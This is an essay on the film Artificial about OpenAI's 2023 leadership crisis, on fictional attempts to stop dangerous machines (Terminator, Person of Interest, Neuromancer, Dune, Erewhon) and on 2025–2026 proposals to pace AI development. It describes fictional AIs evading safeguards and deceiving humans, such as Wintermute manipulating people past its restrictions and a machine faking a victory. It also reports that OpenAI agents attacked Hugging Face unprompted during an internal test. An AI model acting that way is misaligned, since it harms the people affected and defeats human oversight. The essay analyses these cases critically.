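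OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and the company's March 2024 summary of that review also attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety or the pace of development. The finding is not conclusive, because OpenAI published only a summary and Altman was running the company again by then. It still counts against treating the dismissal as a failed attempt to stop a dangerous machine. The Daily Beast says that in the film Sutskever acts against practices that are "deceptive and dangerous", but the board's public statement supports only "deceptive".

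The real Sutskever also changed sides. Three days after the dismissal he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it, and he signed the staff letter. A dramatist can present this as a change of mind or as a surrender, but the public record doesn't show which it was.

Hinton's history only partly fits the role of the wise teacher. When he left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, he said that until recently he had thought machines cleverer than people were thirty to fifty years away, or more. In 2015 he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to the *New Yorker* journalist Raffi Khatchadourian, who was there. In that conversation Hinton was the creator in a warning scene, and his answer was one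 of the more honest on this subject.

Small changes can also alter the meaning of a real remark. Artportal reports that in the film, Hinton describes Altman as a man who could land on an island of cannibals and soon be their king. The investor Paul Graham wrote something very similar about Altman in a 2008 essay on raising money, but he meant it as praise, while Hinton means it as a warning. Artportal also describes a scene in which another AI pioneer, Yann LeCun, mocks Sutskever by asking an audience whether they have seen *2001*. The reporter does not know whether this happened, but thinks the scene conveys how little the field respected Sutskever's hopes.

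### The reviews

Most of the early reviews were favourable, and one critic compared the film to *Colossus*. TheWrap admired Rich's effort to show the good intentions behind OpenAI but found the film "ungracefully didactic" at moments. The Daily Beast called it engrossing and thought Borisov was the best thing in it, but found its attack on greedy, vain technologists too familiar to be revealing. Filmweb's critic thought a weaker director would have turned the script into a list of facts from Wikipedia.

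ScreenAnarchy's review is the main dissent. Its critic expected almost universal praise for the film simply because so many people fear its subject, but thought the script reduced Sutskever to "a mere function", obsessed first with his creation and then with the catastrophe it might cause. The film argues that AI is dangerous because of the moral failings of the people who make it, but the critic found very few real human interactions that show those failings.

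Critics on both sides disliked Barinholtz's Musk. ScreenAnarchy called him an on-the-nose parody, and The Daily Beast blamed his "cartoonish faces" for spoiling the early scenes. Artportal uses him to ask whether a drama about recent events should give its characters reputations they acquired only later. Audiences in 2026 have strong opinions about Musk. If the film presents him as a clown in 2015, viewers will struggle to see why intelligent people trusted him with so much, and their mistake is part of what the story has to explain.

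### Why did Amazon drop the film?

Amazon MGM Studios paid for *Artificial* and planned to release it. The usual figure for the cost is $40 million, though No Film School's *Why is Amazon Shelving The $75M Luca Guadagnino-Directed Sam Altman Biopic?* gives $75 million. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI. According to Paul in *Reel Trouble*, it paid $15 billion upfront and would pay the rest when OpenAI met certain conditions, on top of an earlier $38 billion cloud computing deal. In June, with the film nearly finished, the studio dropped it.

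In a public statement reported in ABC Audio's *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' will no longer be released by Amazon MGM Studios* (2026), Amazon MGM Studios praised Guadagnino and said that the film would be "better served" by a different studio, but did not explain why. Press reports gave a reason from inside the company, that Guadagnino's final cut was "markedly darker" than Rich's script.

Many writers have inferred that Amazon was protecting its investment. The ynet review states this as fact, while The Daily Beast says only that it is easy to assume. Attack of the Fanboy's *Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman movie 'Artificial' was almost finished* relays a *Variety* report that Amazon had known the script since before Guadagnino joined, and that test screenings had gone well. This casts some doubt on the official explanation but doesn't refute it, because a director can make a familiar script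 much darker.

The other studios' behaviour also complicates the inference. The Peoples Movies' *Andrew Garfield as Sam Altman* reports that A24, Netflix, Focus Features, Mubi and a Warner Bros label all turned the film down before Neon bought it for an estimated $20 million. They too may have feared powerful people, or they may have doubted that the film would sell. Amazon also let rivals see it and said it was helping to find it a new home, which would be odd if Amazon wanted to suppress the film. The timing makes a conflict of interest a reasonable suspicion and perhaps the most likely explanation, but nobody has published evidence of who made the decision or what they said to one another.

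Guadagnino would not say much while he was looking for a buyer. When he was asked on Italian television why people saw the film as dangerous, he spoke of "industrial policies that are certainly not new", according to Dark Horizons' *Guadagnino Not Surprised By “Artificial” Dump*. He recalled that CBS had cancelled a mini-series about Ronald and Nancy Reagan in 2003 after conservatives complained.

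### Playing someone who can answer back

Unlike von Neumann, who cannot object to what Labatut has his widow say about him, Altman can respond to his portrayal, and so far he has been mild. The News International's *Andrew Garfield says playing Sam Altman left him scared of AI* reports that Altman, who was going by the trailer, was sure the film would be inaccurate but hoped it would be funny, and thought Garfield had caught his mannerisms.

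Garfield has never met Altman. Geo News' *Andrew Garfield says playing Sam Altman left him mistrustful of AI* (2026) reports that he told *Esquire* he worked from the script, court transcripts and interviews, and that he called playing a living person a heavy responsibility. Court transcripts are a good source for what people said under oath but much less useful for what Altman and Sutskever said to each other in private, so a film about their friendship has to invent much of that dialogue.

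The real story is also unfinished. Rich said at the premiere that he had written the film to warn humanity, and one of its closing texts concerns Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who had joined the calls to slow AI development only weeks earlier. Jones could prove Forbin's fears right by ending *Colossus* with the machine taking over the world. *Artificial* has to stop in 2026, when nobody has built a superintelligence, so Guadagnino and Rich can make the audience fear one but cannot show that Sutskever's fear was justified.

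Even a trivial event can be hard to establish when living witnesses disagree about it. Altman told *Vanity Fair* that he had walked into the filming near his house in San Francisco, seen a man dressed like him, and exchanged waves. Radar's *Andrew Garfield Says He Doesn't Want to Make 'Really Powerful Enemies'* reports that Garfield replied, in a *GQ* interview published on 4 November, "I wasn't there." He said the crew had been told that Altman was away, and he ruled out a body double. An OpenAI representative told *GQ* that Altman was at home and did wave.

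## Can anyone stop the inventor in time?

In *Artificial*, Ilya Sutskever tries to stop Sam Altman by persuading a board to dismiss him, and Altman is soon back. Characters in other stories have tried guns, explosives and time machines. A story whose heroes try to stop the machine from ever being built is a *prevention plot*. The heroes rarely set out their reasoning, but it usually has four premises:

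1. If someone builds the machine, it will bring about a catastrophe.
2. The heroes know this.
3. Stopping this person or project will prevent the catastrophe.
4. The means of stopping it are permissible.

Anyone who accepts all four has little excuse for not trying to stop the inventor. Writers seldom question the danger, because the story depends on it, but they make the heroes struggle with the other three. Time travel is popular in these plots because it lets the heroes know what the machine will do. A soldier from the future can report what happened, while the attackers in *Transcendence* are only guessing what Will Caster's machine will do, and they hasten the outcome by shooting him.

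### Sarah Connor and Miles Dyson

In *Terminator 2* (1991), Sarah Connor knows that a defence computer called Skynet will become self-aware on 29 August 1997. When its makers try to turn it off, it will start a nuclear war, which the characters call Judgment Day. She learned of the war in 1984 from a soldier from the future who was protecting her from a Terminator, a killing machine that Skynet had sent back in time. Her violent attempts to prevent the war have put her in a psychiatric hospital. Nobody else, including her doctors, has much reason to believe her, and even her young son, John, thinks she is deluded.

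Another Terminator, which the human resistance has reprogrammed to protect John, tells Sarah that Skynet will come from the work of Miles Dyson, an engineer developing a revolutionary microprocessor at a company called Cyberdyne. After a nightmare about the war, Sarah goes to Dyson's house to kill him. She shoots and wounds him, but with his wife and son in the room she can't bring herself to kill him, even though she still believes that his death would save billions of people. Sisson (2022), in *Terminator 2*, counts this decision among the film's moral dilemmas.

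The director, James Cameron, and his co-writer, William Wisher, wrote Sarah as someone who has become rather like a Terminator, especially when she goes after Dyson. Skynet sent its killer back to 1984 to find her because of what her unborn son would do to it, and now she is hunting a man because of what his invention will do. Her cause is far better, but for a few minutes she acts as Skynet did, believing that one death will prevent a disaster.

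John and the friendly Terminator arrive and try talking to Dyson instead. The Terminator cuts the flesh from its forearm to show him the metal underneath. It matches the metal arm in Dyson's laboratory, which Cyberdyne kept from the Terminator of 1984 along with a damaged chip. Dyson has been basing his research on both. This is more convincing evidence than anyone could have shown Charles Forbin or Evelyn Caster, and once Dyson hears what Skynet will do, he decides to destroy his own work.

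Killing Dyson would probably have failed anyway, because his colleagues at Cyberdyne could have gone on studying the chip and the arm. Because he is alive, Dyson can get Sarah and the others into the building and show them what to destroy. The police shoot him during the raid, and he sets off the explosives as he dies. John throws the chip and the arm into a vat of molten steel, and the friendly Terminator asks Sarah to lower it into the steel too, because engineers could also build Skynet from its parts.

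### A congressman's life

In the television series *Person of Interest*, the heroes try persuasion and it fails. Harold Finch built a surveillance system called the Machine for the American government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It predicts terrorism, but it also identifies people about to be involved in ordinary violent crimes. The government ignores those cases, so Finch and a small team investigate them. The team must work out what the danger is, because the Machine only identifies the person.

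In the episode "Death Benefit" (2014), the person is a congressman, Roger McCourt. The team tries to protect him and finds that gunmen from a company called Decima want to protect him too. Decima controls a rival machine, Samaritan, which needs the government's surveillance feeds. McCourt admits he agreed to help with favourable legislation in exchange for stock tips. The team concludes that the Machine wants them to kill McCourt before he lets Samaritan take over, not to save him.

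Finch has always believed that the Machine would order a death only if a great many lives depended on it, so he can't dismiss the order, but he can't accept it either. He tries to change McCourt's mind and fails. His colleagues John Reese and Sameen Shaw are willing to kill McCourt, but the police arrive, and the team has to flee and leave him alive. The refusal is Finch's, though critics and fans sometimes attribute it to the whole team. It might not have saved McCourt if the police had arrived later.

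The team knows much less than Sarah did. They have inferred a death sentence from a computer naming somebody, which it does every week, usually so that they can prevent a killing. Even if they have read it correctly, they are trusting one machine's forecast about another. Most people accept killing in defence of others only when an attack is close and nothing milder will stop it. McCourt is about to help with a piece of legislation, not attack anyone. He has also just confessed to corruption, so exposing him might have been enough, if there was time.

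In the season's last episode, "Deus Ex Machina", a violent group called Vigilance, which opposes government surveillance, puts Finch and several officials on trial. John Greer, the head of Decima, then tells the group's leader that he recruited him anonymously in 2010 and has been using Vigilance for his own ends ever since. A bomb destroys the building, and a senator who sees the explosion authorises Samaritan. The machine's most determined opponents have thus supplied the reason for switching it on. Samaritan identifies the members of Vigilance so that the police can kill them. Greer now has the most powerful machine in the world at his disposal, but he asks it what its commands are.

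Root, another member of the team, says that once McCourt was left alive, their task changed from stopping Samaritan to surviving it. By her account, Finch's scruple did great harm. But Greer had been preparing for about four years, and someone that patient could have found another congressman. The series never shows what would have happened if McCourt had died, so viewers can't tell whether sparing him made any difference.

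### Blame in advance

When Sarah accuses Dyson of causing the war, he protests that she is judging him for things he hasn't done yet. He is right that she can't blame him for the war, because if he stops, he will never have caused it. In Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report" (1956), the police arrest people for murders they are going to commit, and their chief concedes that in a sense these people are innocent. Victor Frankenstein similarly tears up the female creature because of what she might do.

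However, it can be right to stop someone who isn't to blame. A health authority can isolate a traveller with a dangerous infection, but it owes him an explanation and decent treatment, and it should do no more to him than the danger requires. Sarah could have justified burning Dyson's files or locking him out of his laboratory on these grounds. Shooting him before anyone had spoken to him is much harder to defend.

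It is also odd to be certain enough of Dyson's future to kill him for it. Shooting him can change the future only if it isn't fixed, and in that case he may be able to change it himself, as he does after a single conversation. The case for killing an inventor is strongest when he has heard the evidence and ignores it, which is closer to McCourt's situation than to Dyson's.

Dyson bears some blame for what he has done so far. He once asked his employers where the strange chip came from, they told him not to ask, and he went on using it. That is a small case of the culpable ignorance that Aristotle described. But he could not have known that his processor would lead to a war until the Terminator visited him. If he had gone back to work the next morning, he would have been responsible for much of what followed.

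### Judgment Day comes back

Sarah ends *Terminator 2* with some hope for the future. Two of the sequels take that hope away in different ways, and both give reasons to doubt that stopping one project is enough.

*Terminator 3* (2003) brings back Skynet. The war did not come in 1997, and the adult John is living as a nomad when a new Terminator arrives to protect him. As quoted by TV Tropes, it tells him, "You only postponed it. Judgment Day is inevitable." A military contractor has acquired what was left of Cyberdyne and continued the work. The general in charge, Robert Brewster, is under pressure to activate Skynet to fight a computer virus, and doesn't realise that the virus is Skynet. John arrives too late to stop him. He then looks for Skynet's central computer to destroy it, but finds only an old fallout shelter. There is no central computer because Skynet is software that has spread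 across the world's networks.

The Terminator's word "inevitable" is too strong for these events, which show only that Sarah's sabotage was incomplete and that John came too late. If he had reached Brewster earlier, or Brewster had resisted the pressure, the day might have ended differently. It also seems ungrateful to say that Sarah and Dyson "only" postponed the war, since they gave everyone on Earth about six more years. Fangoria's *It's Time To Appreciate TERMINATOR 3* defends the film in roughly this way, arguing that it doesn't cancel its predecessor's message, because people and machines are fighting across time and people can win only by continuing to try.

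*Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) ignores *Terminator 3*. Sarah destroyed the right project, so Skynet never comes to exist, although a Terminator it had already sent back kills John in 1998. Many years later, a soldier from 2042 tells Sarah about Legion, an artificial intelligence that somebody else developed for cyberwarfare and that has caused another nuclear apocalypse.

That is a more serious problem for prevention than the delay in *Terminator 3*, since even perfect sabotage of Cyberdyne would not have prevented Legion. But Sarah and her companions don't look for the people who will make Legion. They spend the film protecting Dani Ramos, a young woman who will lead the resistance, and at the end they drive off to prepare for the war. Sarah no longer tries to prevent it, though she has no evidence that Legion's engineers would be harder to persuade than Dyson was.

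### Why the sequels undo the ending

Judgment Day returns mainly because a series about killer robots from the future needs that future to happen. *'Terminator 3': Average movie, fantastic ending* calls the good news at the end of *Terminator 2* "a potential disaster" for anyone who wanted to build a franchise.

Cameron and Wisher meant to leave no room for another film. They shot an ending set in 2029, in which an elderly Sarah explains that Skynet was never created and John, now a senator, plays with his daughter in a park. Cameron replaced it with a shot of the road ahead, which he thought would be more memorable. The new ending also left the future open. He admitted in 1991 that success might bring "some economic pressure" to make a sequel, and the film earned about $520 million. Within a year Mario Kassar, who had helped make it, announced plans for a third.

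Kassar's company went bankrupt, and Cameron eventually decided that he had already told the whole story. But Kassar and his former partner acquired the rights and hired another director. The project continued without Cameron, much as work on Skynet continued after Cyberdyne lost Dyson.

The Escapist counts four deliberately disconnected sequels between 2003 and 2019, three of them billed as the one true sequel to *Terminator 2*. Cameron, who returned as a producer of *Dark Fate*, said, "we're pretending the other films were a bad dream". Each new team therefore had to undo Sarah's victory again, along with the previous team's work.

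These films are poor evidence that nobody can ever stop a dangerous technology, though someone who watches them all may come away believing it. If Sarah's success had lasted, there would have been nothing more to sell, so the series was always going to contain more failures than successes.

### The 117th attempt

The hero of Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, released in American cinemas in February 2026, has given up on preventing the machine. An unnamed man covered in wires, he walks into a Los Angeles diner and says he has a bomb and comes from a future in which a superintelligence has destroyed humanity. He needs the right combination of customers to help him, and this is his 117th attempt to find it. Tallerico (2026), in *Good Luck Have Fun Don't Die Sam Rockwell Gore Verbinski Film Review*, calls him "kinda the anti-Terminator", because he resembles the people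 who shout about the apocalypse on street corners. His evidence is that he knows things about the customers that a stranger couldn't know, because he has met them all before.

A nine-year-old boy who lives nearby is about to complete the machine. The man has brought safety protocols from about fifty years in the future and wants to install them before the machine becomes conscious. He doesn't propose to stop the boy. According to Cinema Television Music's *Verbinski*, he tells the diners that "artificial superintelligence is an inevitability in all timelines".

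This plan spares him Sarah's dilemma, since nobody has to kill a child, but it is still violent. He takes a restaurant hostage and talks a customer named Bob into acting as a decoy, and the police shoot Bob dead. Two more of his recruits die that night. He has presumably watched many others die on earlier attempts, and he may find it easier to sacrifice people because he expects to start the evening again.

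The survivors find the boy in a hidden room, sitting on a heap of electronic junk and typing. Bui explains in *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don’t Die’s Cliffhanger Ending Was Intentional* that the machine is already conscious and is using the boy, a clone, to upgrade itself. He is therefore not its creator in any useful sense. The machine was also responsible for the gunmen who chased the group, and the couple who live with the boy are not his parents. The man has been trying to arrive before the machine wakes up, but he is too late.

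One of his recruits, Ingrid, has a painful allergy to electronic devices. She fights through whirling cables to plug in the protocols, and the machine draws her into a virtual world. It tells her that she is pregnant and that the man from the future is her son. She could spare him his miserable life by staying there. She refuses and installs the protocols. Teenagers whom the machine had controlled through their phones recover, missing friends turn out to be alive, and everyone celebrates. Then the man senses that something is wrong, apologises to Ingrid and uses his time machine to escape. After he leaves, Ingrid realises that the machine has faked the victory and that she is still inside the simulation.

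A happy ending is a fitting trap for this machine to set. In /Film's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die Director Gore Verbinski Explains Why His* (2026), Verbinski says its original task was to keep people engaged, so, unlike Skynet, it wants them to like it. Cinema Television Music points out that Ingrid's first clue is how neatly everything has been resolved.

The simulation may have started much earlier. While the group waits for its next enemy, its members joke that it might be kittens, a centaur or a pug. A giant centaur made of kittens then attacks the teenagers outside, and at the end Ingrid sees the boy with a pug. The machine could have been making their world out of their conversation. Bui found Verbinski coy about whether they were already trapped by then. If they were, the man can't rely on anything he learned that night, even after 117 attempts.

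In the last scene he is back at the diner with a new plan to give everyone in the world Ingrid's allergy, using rats. Verbinski told Bui that he liked the thought of her disease as the cure, and called "forced abstinence" an interesting idea. The plan works well as a joke about phones, but carrying it out would inflict a painful illness on billions of people without their consent and keep them away from most hospital equipment. It might not protect them either, since the man grew up hiding from the machines and one of their drones still killed his mother.

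In the film, only the man and the machine claim that the machine is inevitable. The man's 117 attempts all begin on the same night, when the boy has almost finished, so he can't know from them what would have happened if someone had intervened ten years earlier. The machine repeats the claim to Ingrid while trying to make her give up. Even if they are both right, people would not need to prevent the machine for ever. The protocols will exist in about fifty years, so delaying the machine until then would serve the same purpose as sending a time traveller.

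Verbinski himself seems unsure. He told The Austin Chronicle that AI is coming and that at some point fear won't help, but in the same interview he asked whether the fact that someone is going to make a harmful thing can "justify that we should beat them to it".

### How much difference does one project make?

Nathan Bateman's inevitability claim in *Ex Machina* confuses the idea that somebody will probably build the machine with the idea that it makes no difference whether one particular person does. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows that the first can be true when the second is far from true.

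Suppose five teams are trying to build a superintelligence, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding by some date. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67 per cent. If somebody stops one team, that chance falls to about 59 per cent.

| Number of teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance after stopping one team | Reduction |
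|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 16 points |
| 5 | 67% | 59% | 8 points |
| 10 | 89% | 87% | about 3 points |

If there is only one team, the inventor's refusal keeps the machine from being built, as Sarah hoped when she went after Dyson. With five teams, someone will probably build it whatever one team does. But stopping one team still prevents the 8 per cent of cases in which only that team would have succeeded. If the machine were certain to kill all eight billion people on Earth, cutting the risk by 8 percentage points would save about 650 million lives on average, so Nathan's excuse is weak here. It gets stronger only when there are many teams, or when each is almost sure to succeed. If five teams each have a 90 per cent chance, stopping one still leaves the chance that the machine is built above 99.9 per cent.

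The teams' chances would not really be independent, because stopping one team can help the others if its engineers and investors join them. If this raised the chance of each of the remaining four from 20 to 25 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 68 per cent, slightly higher than before anyone interfered. A violent attack could make matters worse by driving the survivors into secrecy or convincing their governments that they must hurry, as the bombing in *Person of Interest* convinces the senator.

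The teams may also share the same obstacles. In the extreme case, the problem is either easy enough for all five to solve or too hard for any of them. The chance that somebody succeeds is then 20 per cent however many are trying, so stopping one team would not reduce it. Finding something that affected every team would be far more useful.

Persuasion, a law or a shared warning can influence every team at once. If all five teams heard the same evidence and became more cautious, so that each had a 10 per cent chance of success instead of 20, the chance that at least one succeeded would fall to 41 per cent. Stopping two of the teams would leave it at 49 per cent. Influencing everyone a little can therefore do more good than stopping one or two teams completely, and it doesn't require violence.

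The heroes of *Terminator 2* had strong evidence for their warning. An engineer who doubted Sarah's story could have examined the chip, the metal arm and the Terminator itself, as Dyson did. But anyone who saw them might also have copied the technology and built the machines the heroes feared, so they melted all three. Dyson, the one expert who could have vouched for them, was already dead, which left John with no proof to show anyone during his following years in hiding.

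## Could a society forbid such machines?

A law would apply to every engineer, whereas the heroes of *Terminator 2* go after only one. Three famous novels describe societies that tried to ban dangerous machines. The people of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) destroy theirs after reading a book. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), a holy war results in a commandment against thinking machines. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), companies may own artificial minds, but a police force watches for any that try to become more intelligent.

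### The Book of the Machines

The narrator of *Erewhon* crosses a mountain range into an unknown country, where a magistrate finds a watch in his pocket and looks at it with hatred. The magistrate takes him to a museum of broken steam engines and old clocks, and the narrator gives up the watch to be added to the collection. The Erewhonians send people to prison for being ill, and he later learns that they consider owning a watch almost as serious as having typhus.

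Centuries earlier, when Erewhon's machinery was improving very fast, a professor wrote a book arguing that machines would eventually replace people. His readers destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years and forbade new inventions. They settled on 271 years after years of argument about a kind of mangle that washerwomen used, which was just new enough to be destroyed.

The narrator translates much of the professor's book. Its main argument has five steps:

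1. Anyone who saw the young Earth, a hot ball with no life on it, would have said that nothing conscious could come from it. Consciousness appeared anyway, so animals may not be the last kind of mind to develop.
2. Machines change much faster than living things. The professor says he fears no existing machine, only "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different".
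3. Machines can already reproduce in a sense, because machines make other machines. They need people's help, but red clover needs the help of bees.
4. People won't necessarily stay in charge just because machines exist to serve them. If they lost all their machines and the knowledge of how to make more, they would die out in six weeks. Anyone who refuses to improve his machines also falls behind a competitor who does.
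5. People can't live without any machines, so they should destroy all those they can spare while they are still able to.

The second step shows that machines are improving quickly but not what they are turning into, since a locomotive is much faster than a horse but no more aware of where it is going. The fourth step is stronger because it does not require a conscious machine. If every mill owner must buy the newest loom or go bankrupt, the owners as a group can no longer do without looms, even though any of them can stop one by pulling a lever.

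The professor also considers the hope that human moral influence will keep the machines under control. He replies that it will never be safe "to repose much trust in the moral sense of any machine".

The civil war over Erewhon's ban killed about half the population. The opponents of machines won, using every known improvement in weapons and inventing several more. They then burned the engineers' workshops and all the books on mechanics. About three hundred years later, when nobody cared much about the issue any more, antiquaries collected the surviving fragments and worked out what each machine had done. By the time the narrator arrives, the Erewhonians could therefore probably rebuild some of their machines, but the ban lasts because hardly anyone wants to break it.

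### Was Butler serious?

Butler first made the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The letter opens by congratulating his generation on its mechanical improvements and ends by calling for war to the death against every machine. If people object that this is impossible, Butler adds, that proves the machines have already enslaved them. In his novel *Erewhon*, a professor makes the argument, and the Erewhonians compromise by destroying only the machines invented in the previous 271 years.

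Butler also has a second Erewhonian writer argue against destroying the machines. This writer regards machines as limbs that people keep outside their bodies, so a man digging with a spade has lengthened his forearm. On this view, destroying machines is a kind of amputation, and rich people have more limbs than poor ones. The Erewhonians measure wealth this way, and the narrator's host is worth at least 500,000 horse-power.

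The comparison with limbs works badly for the kind of machine the professor fears, which can act without its owner, though it works well for a spade, which does nothing until someone picks it up.

Some reviewers thought the chapters on machines were making fun of Darwin. Butler denied this in a preface to *Erewhon* and said he had "the most profound admiration" for Darwin's theory. His target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in another book, which he refused to name. He told Darwin privately that he had developed the idea for fun and that the book was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defence of Christianity. So Butler apparently meant the professor's case to be plausible but wrong.

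Butler took the rival view more seriously. In a 1901 preface, he says he had treated machines differently in a second newspaper article, and that this led him to a theory of life he still believed. His editor reprinted the article, "Lucubratio Ebria", in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

Butler's intentions don't settle whether the professor is right. The passages about flesh-eating plants and cunning potatoes misuse analogy in the way Butler had in mind, but the argument about competition doesn't depend on any resemblance between a steam engine and an animal. It remains a good argument even if Butler wrote it as a joke. Alan Turing later cited *Erewhon* when he discussed thinking machines.

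### Dune's commandment

The revolt against thinking machines in *Dune* happened more than ten thousand years before the story begins, and Herbert says little about it. The novel's glossary calls it the Butlerian Jihad, a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" that lasted 93 years. Many readers take the name as a tribute to Samuel Butler. The crusade left a commandment in the empire's main scripture: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

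Near the beginning, an old woman from a powerful religious order explains the reason to Paul Atreides, the fifteen-year-old hero. She says that people once handed their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, but this only let other men with machines enslave them. She blames those men rather than the machines. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), another of Herbert's characters says that the revolt was against "a machine-attitude as much as the machines".

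The prequels that Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson began publishing in 2002 tell a more familiar story, in which a computer mind called Omnius rules much of humanity. The revolt starts after a robot murders Serena Butler's young son. This changes the reason for the ban. If the trouble was that machines rebelled, an obedient machine would be acceptable. The old woman in *Dune* would still object to it, because its owner could use it to rule everyone else.

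Herbert's ban covers all computers, not just very intelligent ones. People called Mentats train themselves to do the calculations instead. Starship pilots rely on a drug, the spice, that comes from only one planet, so whoever controls that planet can threaten to stop all interstellar travel. The ban was supposed to prevent a few people from enslaving the rest, but Herbert's empire has an emperor, feudal lords and slaves. The ban moved power from the owners of computers to the owners of the spice and the schools that train human minds.

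A religious taboo needs little policing, because people who find thinking machines disgusting will watch their neighbours voluntarily. But it is crude, since it bans pocket calculators along with superintelligence. It also doesn't reach everyone. In *Dune*, the planets Ix and Richese escaped the worst of the revolt against thinking machines and still specialise in machinery. In *God Emperor of Dune*, the emperor foresees that the people of Ix might have built self-improving machines that would hunt humanity to extinction.

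### The Turing police

The law in Gibson's *Neuromancer* is much narrower. Artificial minds are legal, and one of them, Wintermute, even has limited Swiss citizenship, but the law forbids them to make themselves more intelligent. Dixie Flatline, the recorded personality of a dead hacker, explains that every one has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead" and that the Turing police will wipe any that starts working out how to make itself smarter.

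Wintermute wants to join with another artificial mind, Neuromancer, to form something much greater. The law has left it unable to do this alone, so it hires criminals, including a hacker named Case. The police arrest Case, and one of the agents, Michèle, tells him that he does not care about his species, and that people dreamed of making pacts with demons for thousands of years but can only now do it. Her warning is clear and comes in time, but Case will die if he does not finish the job, because his employer has put sacs of poison in his blood. Wintermute then kills the agents in a park, using machines it controls.

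The police detect the plot but cannot protect themselves from the machine they regulate. The safeguards hold until people help Wintermute get around them. Even the last step requires a human to speak a password that Wintermute cannot know, and a member of the family that owns Wintermute speaks it. Her mother had wanted the two minds to join and had built that wish into Wintermute, so a regulator who trusted the owners to want the limits would have been wrong from the start.

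After the two minds join, the new one appears on a screen in Case's hotel room and says it is now the matrix, the worldwide computer network. Case asks, "You running the world now? You God?" It replies, "Things aren't different. Things are things." It talks to its own kind, and has already found another one in the Centauri system, several light years away.

Brown's machine in "Answer" claimed to be God at once, but the one in *Neuromancer* doesn't seem to care about the title. Case buys a new pancreas, goes home and finds work. As far as he can see, the disaster the police feared has not happened. The police were still right to worry, because they couldn't have known that the machine would be more interested in Centauri than in them.

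### What people have actually proposed

Real campaigners want to forbid much less than the Erewhonians did. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

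Critics asked how scientists could agree that a superintelligence was safe before anyone had built one to test. They might learn enough from weaker systems, as engineers test an aircraft's parts before it flies, but nobody knows how well those results would apply to a superintelligence. The scope of the ban is also hard to define. An Erewhonian official needed to know only when a machine was invented, but a company that starts training an AI system doesn't know exactly how capable it will become. A workable ban would therefore probably have to limit something measurable, such as computing power, but the one-sentence statement includes no such limit.

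More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which would begin Good's intelligence explosion. Each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, like the mill owners in the Erewhonian professor's fourth step.

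The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which makes their letter easier to support. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and complains that many opponents ignored the difference between being able to slow down and doing so now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports doubts among the signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. OpenAI, as quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, said only that AI development might speed up so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it.

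Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a character in *Artificial*, signed the letter and went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up the development of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had told them to. He proposes three steps:

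1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

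Amodei does not want to halt training. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Other technology leaders backed Amodei, but Trump refused to slow down, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The complaint has some basis, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. He argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United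 States, but it is awkward to ask China to slow down too while trying to keep it behind.

Others suspected that the essay was marketing for Anthropic's planned sale of shares. That would not make the danger less real. But a leading company may benefit from rules that keep it in the lead, which is a good reason to want outsiders to do the checking.

Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for the AI industry to slow down but expected research to continue. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during an internal test at OpenAI and involved an unreleased model.

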